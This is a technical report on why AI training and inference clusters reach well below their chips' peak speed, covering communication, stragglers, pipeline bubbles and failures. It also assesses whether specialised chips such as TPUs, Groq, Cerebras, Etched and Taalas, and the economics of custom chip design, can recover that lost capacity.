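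The typical symptom is that extra chips bring less and less extra speed. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) reports this for the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Going from 128 to 2,048 H100s cut the speed per GPU by 37%. Power per GPU fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so a power meter would hardly have shown the problem. The slowdown was partly due to how the model was divided among the GPUs. In the paper's largest experiments, also on 2,048 GPUs, adding tensor parallelism raised speed by 53%.

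Fernandez and colleagues compared two GPU generations, and their comparison became a standard argument that faster arithmetic isn't enough. With the best arrangement they found for each, MFU was 60% on A100s and 41% on H100s. The H100 had more than three times the A100's 16-bit speed but only 50% more bandwidth to memory and between GPUs. It still did about 2.2 times as much useful work. They concluded that further gains in arithmetic speed would bring only marginal improvements unless networks and memory improved too.

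Epoch AI calculated how far training could grow before this became a serious obstacle, assuming dense models, 2024 hardware and runs of at most three months. In its model, chips spent more time moving data than calculating in runs beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The limit was lower for H100s than for A100s, because the H100's faster arithmetic made the imbalance worse. Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach the limit in about three years. Under a more generous estimate of how large batches can become, utilisation would start to fall only at around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

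A harder limit, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall, comes at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Each exchange between chips takes a minimum time, perhaps 9 microseconds, even if there is hardly any data to send. A model with 120 layers needs at least 480 exchanges in sequence in every training step, so each step takes at least about 4 milliseconds. Larger models need more steps, and by around 400 trillion parameters a three-month run would have at most 4 milliseconds per step. Adding chips doesn't help at that point. Epoch AI also found that latency had improved more slowly than any other hardware measure it looked at.

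### What better networks can't fix

Hardware makers have since worked hard on networks. TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Face a Networking Bottleneck as GPU Clusters Grow* cites market research showing that sales of Ethernet switches for AI clusters more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia now joins 72 GPUs with fast links, up from eight. The imbalance has got worse in servers that keep the older eight-GPU design. *GPUs for LLMs*, a set of personal study notes, calculates that the B200 needs batches 2.25 times as large as the H100 to hide traffic between servers, because it does arithmetic 2.25 times as fast but the network between servers is no faster.

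More bandwidth can also only help so much, because a faster link shortens the transfer between GPUs but not the wait for the last GPU to be ready. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) examined about 300,000 exchanges between GPUs in the training of four language models. The GPUs in each group were identical, and under tensor parallelism they had identical work. Even so, they arrived at each exchange hundreds or thousands of microseconds apart, and the early ones had to wait. In a group of eight, waiting could take up nearly 40% of the communication time in tensor parallelism.

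The slowest GPU changed from one exchange to the next, which rules out a single faulty device. Devraj and colleagues traced 78% of the delay to small differences in how long the same matrix multiplications took. They suspect these differences arise because GPUs continually adjust their clock speed. Holding the clock speed constant reduced the delay but slowed training by up to 14%.

GPUs in larger groups wait longer, since the slowest of 72 will usually be slower than the slowest of eight. Devraj and colleagues estimate that keeping communication below 12% of the training time in a group of 72 requires 3.3 times the bandwidth per GPU that current simulators predict. This qualifies the 2024 conclusion, because better networks help, but chips that work in lockstep also need to run at nearly the same speed. A more specialised chip that adjusts its clock in the same way could have the same problem.

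### Idle stages in the pipeline

Pipeline parallelism also leaves chips idle. When a batch enters the pipeline, the last stage has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the early stages later run out of work while the last one finishes. Engineers call this idle time a pipeline bubble. To shrink it, they split the batch into micro-batches and feed them in one after another.

Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and each stage takes the same time over each micro-batch. Every stage then has m units of work. The last stage starts p − 1 units late, so the whole batch takes m + p − 1 units, and every stage is idle for p − 1 of them:

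idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

If the engineers sent the whole batch through 8 stages in one piece, only one stage would be working at any moment, and the idle share would be 7/8. Splitting the batch into 32 micro-batches reduces the idle share to 7/39, or 18%, and splitting it into 128 reduces it to 5%.

Using more micro-batches is often impossible, because a batch contains a limited amount of text. Above a certain size, the model learns little more from a larger batch, and cutting a batch into very small pieces lowers the arithmetic intensity. A company that adds chips to finish sooner faces this limit. Suppose a batch has 1,024 sequences of text and the cluster runs 32 pipelines side by side. Each pipeline gets 32 sequences and loses 18% of its capacity. With twice as many chips and 64 pipelines, each gets 16 sequences and loses 7/23, or 30%.

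An engineer can recognise a bubble because its pattern repeats in every training step and it shrinks when she adds micro-batches. The formula doesn't include the chip's speed. If every stage becomes twice as fast, the idle time and the working time both halve, so the idle share stays at 18%. That share does depend on the number of stages, so a chip with more memory could help indirectly by fitting the model into fewer stages.

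### Slow machines and broken ones

Because all the chips in a run depend on each other's results, one slow machine can hold up thousands of others. *GUARD* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes what Amazon found in its own clusters, including "grey nodes", which are machines that pass the usual health checks but run slowly in real training. Overheating is one cause. In one comparison, a GPU at 50°C ran at 1.93 GHz and another at 77°C ran at 1.38 GHz. Network faults can also go unnoticed, because when a GPU's network adapter fails, the software sends its data through another GPU's adapter, which then has to carry twice the traffic. Poor settings on the servers' ordinary CPUs could reduce training speed by up to 15%.

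With only standard tests, the average MFU on Amazon's cluster was 5%. A basic version of a more realistic test raised it to 10%, and the full monitoring system raised it to 17%. The average training step fell from 17 seconds to 10. Liu and colleagues changed neither the model nor the type of chip, so a company that looked only at the first figure could have badly misjudged GPUs.

Other companies have similar trouble. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites two studies of production clusters. Wu and colleagues found slow machines in 59% of jobs that used 512 to 1,024 GPUs, with an average delay of about 35%. Lin and colleagues found that 42.5% of jobs had stragglers (chips or machines that lag behind the rest), which wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. Lin's team attributed the stragglers mostly to unevenly divided work, such as pipeline stages of different lengths, and to pauses while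 software cleared its memory, and less to broken hardware.

Zhang and Shen (2025), in *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs*, also attributed stragglers to the CPUs and the network, and found none caused by GPU arithmetic. They counted a worker as a straggler only if it was more than 20% slower than the fastest, which may explain why their result seems to contradict that of Devraj and colleagues. They also used small models and a record of jobs from 2017, so their figure of 24% wasted GPU capacity is weak evidence about large language models.

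Outright failures are easier to see, because training stops. Lablup, a South Korean software company, followed the training of an MoE model with 102 billion parameters on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s. In 1,294 hours, 23 runs ended abnormally, or about one every 56 hours. After a failure, engineers go back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and lose the work done since then. The average loss was 59 minutes. Lost work and saving checkpoints together took up between 1.8% and 3.2% of the time, depending on the phase of training. Reloading the model and data took another 33 minutes on average.

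These losses are small but grow with the size of the cluster. Lablup cites Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. A standard formula gives the best interval between checkpoints as √(2 × time to save × time between failures). Lablup's cluster took 18 seconds to save a checkpoint. If failures come every 56 hours, the best interval is then 45 minutes, and saving checkpoints and redoing lost work together take up 1.3% of the time. If failures come every three hours, the best interval falls to about 10 minutes and the share of time lost rises to 6%. A 33-minute reload after each failure would take up almost another fifth of the time, so very large clusters need faster restarts.

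Some faults appear only at full scale. Lablup's cluster passed its tests with two to four servers, but with 60 servers it needed more than eight hours to start training. All the servers were requesting small, scattered pieces of data at once, which overwhelmed the storage system. GPU monitoring alone would not have revealed this cause. The companies involved reorganised the files and cut the start-up time to less than eight minutes.

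Slow machines lower a run's MFU, while failures and restarts mostly show up in its goodput.

### Gaps between jobs

A cluster can also have no jobs running, as in the quiet periods that The Information described at xAI. This is easy to spot because the scheduling records show no job on the machines.

There is little published evidence on the size of such gaps. In Lablup's cluster, the main training job occupied its 60 servers for 96.6% of the time, but the cluster was devoted to training one model. An occupied server also isn't necessarily training. Of 104 sessions that staff started by hand, only 13 reached training. When staff had to restart the job after a breakdown, the median downtime was 3.3 hours and the longest was 53 hours. Long delays often began at night or at a weekend.

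Large jobs leave gaps in server use because they need all of their machines at once. A job for 60 servers can't start with 59, so the 59 have to wait or run smaller jobs. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers, but staff often used them for other work. In one case, servers couldn't rejoin the cluster after a hardware replacement because nobody had renewed the software licences, and the job failed to start for hours.

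Lablup also cites a median GPU utilisation of about 52% in Microsoft's production clusters, but that figure doesn't separate the hours when GPUs had no job from the time they spent waiting during jobs.

### How the losses multiply

Each loss applies to what the others have left over. Suppose that a run's chips reach 75% of their peak while they are calculating, and that communication leaves 80% of the time for calculation. The pipeline with 8 stages and 32 micro-batches keeps 82% of that, and slow machines and failures leave 90%:

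0.75 × 0.80 × 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.44

The numbers are illustrative, but none is extreme. The 75% could come almost entirely from clock speed, since Pedersen and colleagues' H100 could sustain only about 74% of its official peak. Four moderate losses are enough to reduce utilisation to 44%, close to the best figures that companies report. If the cluster is idle for a fifth of the time, the average falls to 35%.

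An engineer has to be careful not to count the same loss twice. A GPU usually waits for a slow partner while they are exchanging data, so the delay can be counted either as communication or as the effect of a slow machine. She must also decide whether to include failures in the calculation. If she leaves them out, the loss from slow machines might be only 5%, and the result would be 47%.

In this example, a new chip that had the same official peak but reached 100% of it instead of 75% would raise utilisation from 44% to 55%. Utilisation would rise to 59% if communication sped up as much as calculation, but the network would be no faster. Work that used to take 80 seconds of calculation and 20 of communication would now take 60 and 20, so communication would take up a quarter of the time instead of a fifth. The H100 fell behind the A100 in Fernandez and colleagues' tests for the same reason.

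Generality is only part of the cause even of the losses that do start in the chip. A GPU designer has to choose one balance of arithmetic and memory for many kinds of customer, and a chip built only for generation could have a balance better suited to it. Circuits that AI doesn't use may also consume some power. But MFU compares a chip only with its own peak, so it doesn't measure the chip area those circuits take up. A GPU could score 100% even if half its silicon were used for functions that no AI company needs.

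| Loss | Where the cause mainly lies | Is the chip's generality to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock slows under heavy load | Chip, cooling | Perhaps a little |
| Memory waits in ordinary training | Chip, software | Partly |
| Memory waits in generation | Chip | Partly, through its balance of arithmetic and bandwidth |
| Idle chips while the longest answers finish | Software | No |
| Data transfers between chips | Network, software | No |
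| Waits caused by small differences in speed | Chip | Probably not |
| Pipeline idle time | Software | No |
| Overheated or misconfigured machines | Organisation | No |
| Failures and slow restarts | Chip and network reliability, software | No |
| Gaps between jobs | Organisation | No |

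## Judging which losses a specialised design can recover

Some of these losses begin in the chip or in its links to other chips, and designers have tried to reduce them in several ways. Some rearrange the multipliers, others move the memory onto the processor, and one start-up has built a single language model into the silicon. Because utilisation cannot exceed 100%, there is a limit to how much any of these designs can gain from improving it alone.

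### The ceiling on better utilisation

If a chip's official peak stays the same, raising its MFU to 100% multiplies its output by 1 divided by the original MFU. A run at 40% could therefore speed up by at most 2.5 times, and Beam's run at 21% by at most 4.8 times. The practical limit is lower because an H100 under heavy load can sustain only about 74% of its peak, so even a perfect supply of data would speed up a 40% run by only about 1.85 times.

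The other losses reduce the gain further. In the earlier example, chips reached 75% of their peak while calculating, and communication, pipeline gaps and faulty machines brought the result down to 44%. If a new design halved the calculation loss, the chips would reach 87.5% while calculating. Output would then rise by a factor of 1.17 if the other factors kept their values, but that would require data transfers to speed up too. If the transfers took as long as before, a step that took 80 seconds of calculation and 20 of communication would now take 68.6 and 20, and output would rise by a factor of only 1.13.

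Text generation leaves far more room for improvement. An H100 serving one user at 16-bit precision runs at 0.3% of its peak speed, so raising utilisation could make it at most about 300 times faster. No chip gets near that, but the potential gain helps explain why most of the unusual designs are for inference.

### Grids of multipliers

Google's TPUs use systolic arrays, which are grids of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. As Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* explains, the chip reads data once and sends it through thousands of arithmetic units, which add up the results along the way instead of writing each one to memory. In a 256-by-256 grid, a number can take part in 256 multiplications as it crosses the grid. Nvidia's tensor cores also multiply blocks of numbers at once, but the blocks are much smaller.

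Larger grids fit more arithmetic into the same silicon. Google's TPU v5p used grids of 128 by 128, and the next generation, Trillium, used grids of 256 by 256. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that peak speed doubled on a similar area of silicon, with the same manufacturing process and much lower power.

But a large grid is harder to fill. Google's *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)* warns that when attention heads are 128 or 64 numbers wide, half or more of the grid is idle in part of the attention calculation. It advises developers to make head width a multiple of 256, so the chip constrains the model's design.

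Google's training results show the same problem. *Optimized models tiering*, from the documentation of Google's MaxText training software, lists an MFU of 65.4% for the dense Llama 2 70B on the v5p. The MoE model Mixtral 8x7B reached 52.6% on the v5p but only 35.2% on the newer Trillium, where even the dense Llama 3.1 405B reached only 38.6%. Despite this lower utilisation, each Trillium chip processed 34% more Mixtral tokens per second than a v5p (3,899 compared with 2,909).

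### Fewer bits per number

A multiplier for 4-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 16-bit numbers, and shorter numbers also take less time and energy to move. CSET listed low precision among the features that let AI chips do a calculation with fewer transistors. Lower precision makes results less accurate, which some models can tolerate but many scientific simulations can't.

In practice, speed increases much less than peak performance. Google Cloud tells users of its Ironwood TPU that 8-bit arithmetic can theoretically double their throughput. Liang and Mehta's 28% speedup is what one would expect if work that took 43% of the training time became twice as fast and the rest took as long as before.

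Low precision also doesn't distinguish specialised chips from GPUs. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can calculate at 4 bits and Ironwood can't, so in this respect the GPU is the more specialised chip.

### Keeping the model on the processor

A designer can shorten the wait for parameters by storing them in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor. Groq designed its chips this way, and Nvidia now sells a version called the Groq 3 LPU. According to Nvidia, each LPU has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 trillion bytes per second, about 45 times that of an H100's memory. A compiler plans every calculation and data transfer in advance, which makes the timing predictable.

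The table compares the LPU with chips that use HBM. The figures for Amazon's Trainium2 come from SemiAnalysis. Those for two of Google's eighth-generation TPUs, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, are derived from specifications in Google's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The last column gives the highest share of its peak that a chip can reach when it generates text for one user and does two operations per parameter.

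| Chip | Number format | Operations per byte needed to reach peak | Highest share of peak for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 295 | 0.3% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 16-bit | 226 | 0.4% |
| Google TPU 8t | 4-bit | 1,930 | 0.2% |
| Google TPU 8i | 4-bit | 1,174 | 0.3% |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 8-bit | 8 | 25% |

Trainium2 and the TPU 8i shift the balance between arithmetic and memory only a little, while storing parameters in SRAM changes it far more. But SRAM takes up so much silicon that a chip can't hold much of it. At 8 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 LPUs for its parameters alone, though they would fit on a single H100.

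Spreading a model over so many chips removes much of the wait for memory but creates a new loss, because the chips have to wait for each other. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues at Harvard and Meta (2026) compared eight kinds of accelerator, including an earlier Groq chip with 0.23 GB of SRAM. They calculated that Groq would be among the best choices for generating text with a 70-billion-parameter model if communication between chips took no time, but not once they included realistic communication times.

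Cerebras avoids many of these transfers by making a single processor from a whole silicon wafer. Its CS-3 system has 44 GB of SRAM that can transfer 21 quadrillion bytes per second. That is over 6,000 times an H100's bandwidth, though the CS-3 uses more than 50 times as much silicon. Golden and colleagues report that sending a byte between H100s took about 34,000 times as much energy as moving it 161 millimetres across the wafer. Their printed formula for energy divides power by time instead of multiplying them, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but links between chips do use far more energy than wires within one.

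The measured gain in speed was much smaller than the gain in bandwidth. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and few simultaneous requests, the CS-3 produced each token 4.4 times as fast as the H100. Groq was 3.3 times as fast, and SambaNova, whose chips can be reconfigured to suit a model's calculations, was 2.1 times as fast. The researchers could test Groq and SambaNova only through the companies' online services, which gave them less control.

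The wafer's advantage shrinks as more people use it at once. In the researchers' calculations for a 70-billion-parameter model, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy use for small batches. For larger batches, SambaNova's chips, AMD's and Nvidia's GPUs, and Google's TPU were better.

Cerebras's CS-3 also draws about 80% of its rated power when idle, compared with 20% for the GPUs. Golden and colleagues found that it had to be busy 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. An operator with long gaps between jobs could therefore use more electricity after switching to the more specialised machine. Kundu, Kaur and colleagues (2025) also report that the wafer has better performance per watt than the H100 and B200, but describe problems with manufacturing, cooling and reliability.

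### Separate chips for separate jobs

Google has split its TPU line in two. The 8t has more arithmetic capacity for training, and the 8i has more memory bandwidth and three times as much SRAM for inference. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat explains that Google expected demand for inference to grow and decided the two jobs had become different enough to justify separate chips. He adds that both chips can run various workloads. Using the wrong one sacrifices some efficiency, but an 8i can still train a model.

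Gupta and Mugazambi match many of the new features to particular losses. On the 8t, the units that handle small steps such as rescaling can do more of their work while the main grid is multiplying, which should reduce the low-intensity losses in training. The 8i can keep more of the KV cache in its SRAM, and a dedicated circuit combines results from different parts of the chip. Google also rearranged the links between 8i chips. In a block of 1,024 chips wired as an 8 × 8 × 16 grid, data can need up to 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The new arrangement needs at most seven, which helps MoE models because they constantly send tokens between chips.

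Several of the other improvements have little to do with specialising the processor, and a GPU maker could make them too. Google doubled the bandwidth between chips, built a faster data-centre network and gave the TPUs quicker access to storage. It aims for goodput above 97% on the 8t, mainly by detecting faults and routing around them.

Google claims that the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar, and that the 8i delivers up to 80% more inference performance per dollar. The 8t's 4-bit peak is also 2.7 times Ironwood's 8-bit peak, so the training claim may not involve any improvement in utilisation. In November 2026 Google Cloud still listed both chips as "coming soon", and outsiders had not yet tested them.

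Inference consists of two different jobs. Prefill, which reads the prompt, can process all the tokens in parallel and needs a lot of arithmetic. Decode, which writes the answer, is usually limited by memory access. Nvidia's latest system also splits decode between two kinds of chip. Its Rubin GPUs handle prefill and the attention part of decode, while racks of 256 Groq LPUs run the feed-forward layers, including the experts in MoE models. The GPUs and LPUs have to exchange results for every token.

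Nvidia claims that this combination delivers up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as its older GB200 system, at 400 tokens per second for each user. Part of that gain comes from the system's newer GPUs. Nvidia expects up to five times the GB200's revenue per megawatt from Rubin GPUs alone and up to ten times with LPUs added, which suggests that adding LPUs doubles that revenue. All these figures come from the vendor and apply to a very demanding type of service.

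### Chips that run only transformers

In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that would run only transformers. Etched said that removing the circuits for everything else would raise utilisation to over 90%, from about 30% on a GPU. It also claimed that eight Sohus would replace 160 H100s, which means each Sohu would replace 20. Higher utilisation explains only a factor of three, so the remaining factor of almost seven would have had to come from greater arithmetic capacity on each chip.

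Etched calculated that only 3.3% of an H100's transistors multiply matrices, and attributed most of the rest to programmability. This overstates how much a designer could remove, because multipliers need memory and wiring to supply them with numbers, in a transformer chip as much as in a GPU.

The company also assumed that inference was limited by arithmetic. In its example, each request had 2,048 tokens of input and 128 of output, and the chip worked on many requests at once. This gives about 1,400 operations per byte, well above the level at which arithmetic, rather than memory, limits an H100. Reasoning models produce much longer answers, which makes memory more important.

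Etched wrote that "our chips will be useless" if another architecture replaced transformers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026), the company has since moved from chips for specific models to accelerators that support a variety of architectures. In a press release, Etched (2026) lists Mamba, which is not a transformer, among the models its systems already run.

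The new product mainly targets heat. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) says that current AI chips often sustain less than half of their peak in inference because they slow down as they draw more power. Etched's own multipliers run at less than half the usual voltage and, the company claims, reach over 80% of their peak on large MoE models. The physics is plausible, since the energy per operation falls roughly with the square of the voltage. But transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so the designer needs more of them to get the same speed.

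Etched has had a working chip since early 2026 and installed its first customer's rack in July. That month, eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) noted that the company had released no third-party benchmark results. The 80% figure is therefore still the company's own claim, and the loss it concerns has little to do with chips being general-purpose.

### One model in silicon

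Taalas, a start-up founded in Canada, went further than Etched and built one model's parameters into the chip, so the chip never has to fetch them from separate memory. Its HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article, accepts the figure as real and gives about 2,000 tokens per second for Cerebras and 600 for Groq on the same model. Taalas measured its own chip and Nvidia's B200, but took its figures for the other companies from the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

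The technology site CNX Software (2026) describes the HC1 as using a tenth of the power of Cerebras' chip and costing a twentieth as much to build. Users can't replace the model, but they can change the context length and add low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that adjust the model's behaviour.

This is the closest AI equivalent of a bitcoin miner, and it is just as limited. The HC1 covers 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one piece. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 chips, or fewer with a newer manufacturing process. The owner would have to replace all of them to switch to a different model.

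heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the HC1 a technology demonstrator. In August 2026, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas and said it planned to combine the technology with its own GPUs. As with Nvidia's LPUs, the specialised chip would work beside a GPU instead of replacing it.

### Cost per unit of useful work

The 1/MFU ceiling applies only to gains from utilisation. A specialised chip can exceed it if each operation costs less money or energy, and it can be the better purchase even if its MFU is no higher. A buyer therefore needs to know the cost of the useful work:

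cost per useful operation = cost per chip-hour / (peak operations per hour × MFU)

Heim similarly suggested in *Transformative AI and Compute* that forecasters use effective FLOP/s instead of peak FLOP/s, and asked whether they could compare hardware by benchmark results per dollar.

Patel and colleagues estimate that owning and running an Ironwood TPU costs Google about 44% less than a GB200 GPU, while its peak performance is about 10% lower. At equal model FLOP utilisation (MFU), a useful operation on the TPU therefore costs about 0.56 / 0.90 = 0.62 times as much, a saving of 38%. If the GPU reaches 40% MFU, the TPU needs about 25% to match its cost per useful operation. Patel and colleagues expect the TPU's MFU to be higher than the GPU's, partly because Nvidia's official peaks assume clock speeds the chips can't sustain.

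Most of this saving comes from profit margins. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which charges a much smaller margin than Nvidia does on its chips, networking and other equipment. A cheaper GPU would give the customer the same benefit, and Nvidia could reduce the TPU's advantage by cutting its prices.

Tests of inference show the same pattern. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) published the first third-party results for Ironwood in September, using a large open MoE model at 8 bits. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on its B300. At 20 tokens per second, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 but only 5% more per chip, so nearly all of its advantage came from its lower hourly cost. Users also waited longer for the first token, an average of 5.4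 seconds against 3.75.

SemiAnalysis estimated the hourly costs, and Google's engineers helped to tune the software, so the test wasn't entirely independent. Nvidia still led at 4 bits, though the model's answers were somewhat worse. Nvidia's large GB300 system also delivered about 30% more performance per dollar at some response speeds when it handled prompts and answers on separate GPUs. Google's software for outside customers couldn't yet separate the work in this way well.

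A chip's electricity use can matter as much as its price. If a data centre has a fixed power supply, a chip that needs half the energy per operation lets the owner do twice as much work at the same MFU.

### Better software on the same chips

Operators can often recover lost capacity without buying new chips. Lambda's *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques* reports that its engineers raised MFU above 60% on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, compared with an industry norm of 35% to 45%. For Llama 70B, tuning increased MFU by a factor of 2.11 with no change to the model. Lambda rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in such results, and it used dense Llama models, which are easier to run efficiently than MoE models. Still, 60% is close to the practical maximum, since Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell reached only 70-odd per cent of its peak even in tests designed to maximise its speed. Once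 MFU reaches 60%, further gains from utilisation are limited to a factor of 1.67.

Amazon's work on slow machines, which more than tripled the average MFU of one cluster, points the same way.

The best evidence for inference comes from TileRT, a program for Nvidia GPUs. Conventional software generates text by launching thousands of small GPU programs one after another, and each launch causes a short delay. TileRT combines them into one program that keeps running, so the GPU can calculate, read memory and communicate at the same time. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) reports that TileRT generated 340 tokens per second for a single user on eight B200s. The previous record for the same family of models was 181, on a much larger Nvidia system that used 4-bit numbers. The best earlier result at 8 bits was 114.

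These results also show that memory bandwidth wasn't the only bottleneck. At 8 bits the model reads about 42 GB of parameters per token, and eight B200s have a combined bandwidth of 64 TB per second. Bandwidth alone would therefore allow about 1,500 tokens per second, more than four times what TileRT achieved. Much of the loss comes from short delays that faster memory wouldn't remove.

TileRT has some of the weaknesses of a specialised chip. It serves one request at a time on each group of GPUs and supports only a few models, and a new form of attention can force its developers to redo much of their work. But the operator can return the GPUs to ordinary use whenever demand changes, whereas someone who buys dedicated chips has to decide in advance how much fast capacity to have.

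Software also can't make the GPU's memory faster. SemiAnalysis points out that Cerebras runs dense 70-billion-parameter models faster than any eight-GPU server can. Golden and colleagues likewise attribute most of the differences they measured to hardware. When they switched off the H100's software optimisations, it became up to 2.14 times slower. Comparing Cerebras with a badly tuned GPU could therefore have raised its measured lead from 4.4 times to more than nine.

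Specialised chips need good software too, and often have less of it. Golden and colleagues spent about a year and a half trying to get Llama running on nine racks of Groq chips. In the end they could run only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand.

### How the case differs between training and inference

Little evidence suggests that specialisation recovers much lost capacity in ordinary training. The TPU v5p had higher utilisation than the H100 in Apple's tests, but if both chips had the same peak, that would give it only 1.21 times the output. Lambda gained more than that from tuning alone. Price is a stronger argument for using TPUs in training.

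SRAM chips are a poor fit for training large models. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software stores proposed adjustments and running averages as well as the parameters themselves. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1.1 trillion bytes, which would fill 14 H100s or 2,240 Groq LPUs, before counting intermediate results. A chip with built-in parameters can't train its model at all, because training changes the parameters.

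There is more to recover in inference, but the amount depends on the service. A company that processes large batches at moderate speed can keep its GPUs fairly efficient, and the TPU's measured advantage there is mostly lower cost. SRAM and built-in parameters bring gains that GPU software hasn't matched when individual users need very fast answers.

Reinforcement learning extends some of this opportunity to training. If generation takes 60% of a training step and a specialised chip makes it 4.4 times as fast, as Cerebras did with its small model, training runs 1.9 times as fast. This estimate is optimistic because reinforcement learning usually generates many answers at once, and large batches favour GPUs and TPUs.

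The chip would also have to accept new parameters after every step. In Golden and colleagues' tests, Groq's software could take more than 4,500 seconds to prepare a model, which would be far too slow if it had to be repeated after every step. Google offers the TPU 8i for both inference and reinforcement learning. It can load new parameters like any other TPU, but it still depends on HBM and must perform over a thousand operations per byte read from that memory to reach its peak speed.

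## Judging whether specialised chips will be built and bought

A chip can beat a GPU in every test and still be a bad investment, because somebody has to pay for the design before the first chip exists. A company that needs only a few thousand chips may never earn that money back.

### The break-even volume

The simplest test compares the cost of the design with the saving on each chip:

break-even volume = development cost / saving per chip

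If a design costs $500 million and each chip saves $10,000 compared with buying a GPU for the same work, the company breaks even at 50,000 chips.

The $500 million is realistic. *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (Cherney and Seetharaman, Reuters, 2026) cites industry sources who put the cost of developing an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars. The saving is harder to estimate because companies rarely publish what they pay. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for an Ironwood TPU, which has about the same peak 8-bit performance as Nvidia's B200. Nvidia said in 2024 that the B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000, while Epoch AI estimates $25,000 to $32,000 based on production costs. On these figures, Google would save between $13,000 and $28,000 on each B200 it replaced with an Ironwood.

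Amazon's Trainium2 shows how fast the saving from a specialised chip can shrink. It costs Amazon about $4,000 and has two thirds of the peak performance of Nvidia's H100, which sold for about $25,000. Each Trainium2 therefore saves about $12,400 compared with buying the same peak performance in H100s. Nvidia's next generation, the GB200, offered more than twice the H100's peak performance for $33,000 to $42,000, which cut the saving roughly in half.

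| Custom chip and the GPU it replaces | Saving per custom chip | Break-even volume at $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | $10,000 | 50,000 |
| Google Ironwood for a B200 | $13,000–28,000 | 18,000–38,000 |
| The same, if Nvidia accepted Broadcom's margin | $4,000 | 125,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 for an H100 | $12,400 | 40,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 for a GB200 | $4,600–6,900 | 72,000–110,000 |

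The third row is there because most of Google's saving comes from Nvidia's pricing. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make and an Ironwood about $5,000. Broadcom keeps roughly 60% of what Google pays, and at that margin a B200 would sell for $16,000.

All these figures are rough. They compare peak performance, which assumes equal utilisation. They also leave out most of the networking, and Nvidia's prices include some server equipment that the TPU's price doesn't.

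Software and supporting hardware may also double the development cost, and the chip may not work. Engineers send a finished design to the foundry for a first production run, a step called tape-out. Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* puts the cost of a tape-out at tens of millions of dollars and the wait at about six months, and a failed chip means repeating the step. If development costs double and the company has only a 50% chance of getting a usable chip, every volume in the table quadruples, reaching 500,000 chips in the hardest case.

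Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, enough to pass even that test. A university or mid-sized company that needs 10,000 accelerators does not pass any of the tests.

The test applies to each design separately. A company that splits one chip into a training version and an inference version pays for much of the design work twice and divides its volume between the two. Google can afford this, but a buyer of 200,000 chips probably can't.

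### Why so few companies passed in 2020

CSET equates a thousandfold efficiency gain with 26 years of CPU progress, which implies that CPUs double in efficiency about every 2.6 years. At that rate, a custom chip that only halved the cost of a task would lose its lead in about 2.6 years, possibly before its owner had recovered the design cost. A thousandfold lead would outlast many design cycles, so the move away from CPUs was fairly safe to predict.

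Moving from GPUs to narrower chips offers a much smaller lead, and GPUs are improving quickly. Going by Epoch AI's prices, the cost of one H100's worth of peak performance fell by 34% to 48%, from about $25,000 to between $13,000 and $16,600, when the GB200 arrived about two years after the H100. The TPU's estimated saving per useful operation was 38%, so a custom chip with the same advantage could lose all of it by arriving one GPU generation late.

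Buyers are larger than they were in 2020, when CSET wrote that training a leading AI system could cost $100 million. If custom chips had cut that cost by 40%, a developer would have needed more than twelve such runs to recover a $500 million investment. Google was an early exception because it could use its TPUs throughout its own products.

The economics had changed by 2025, when Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing and OpenAI spent $16.3 billion, according to reports cited in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A saving of 40% on Anthropic's bill would cover the $500 million cost of designing a chip in about ten weeks. Demand has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

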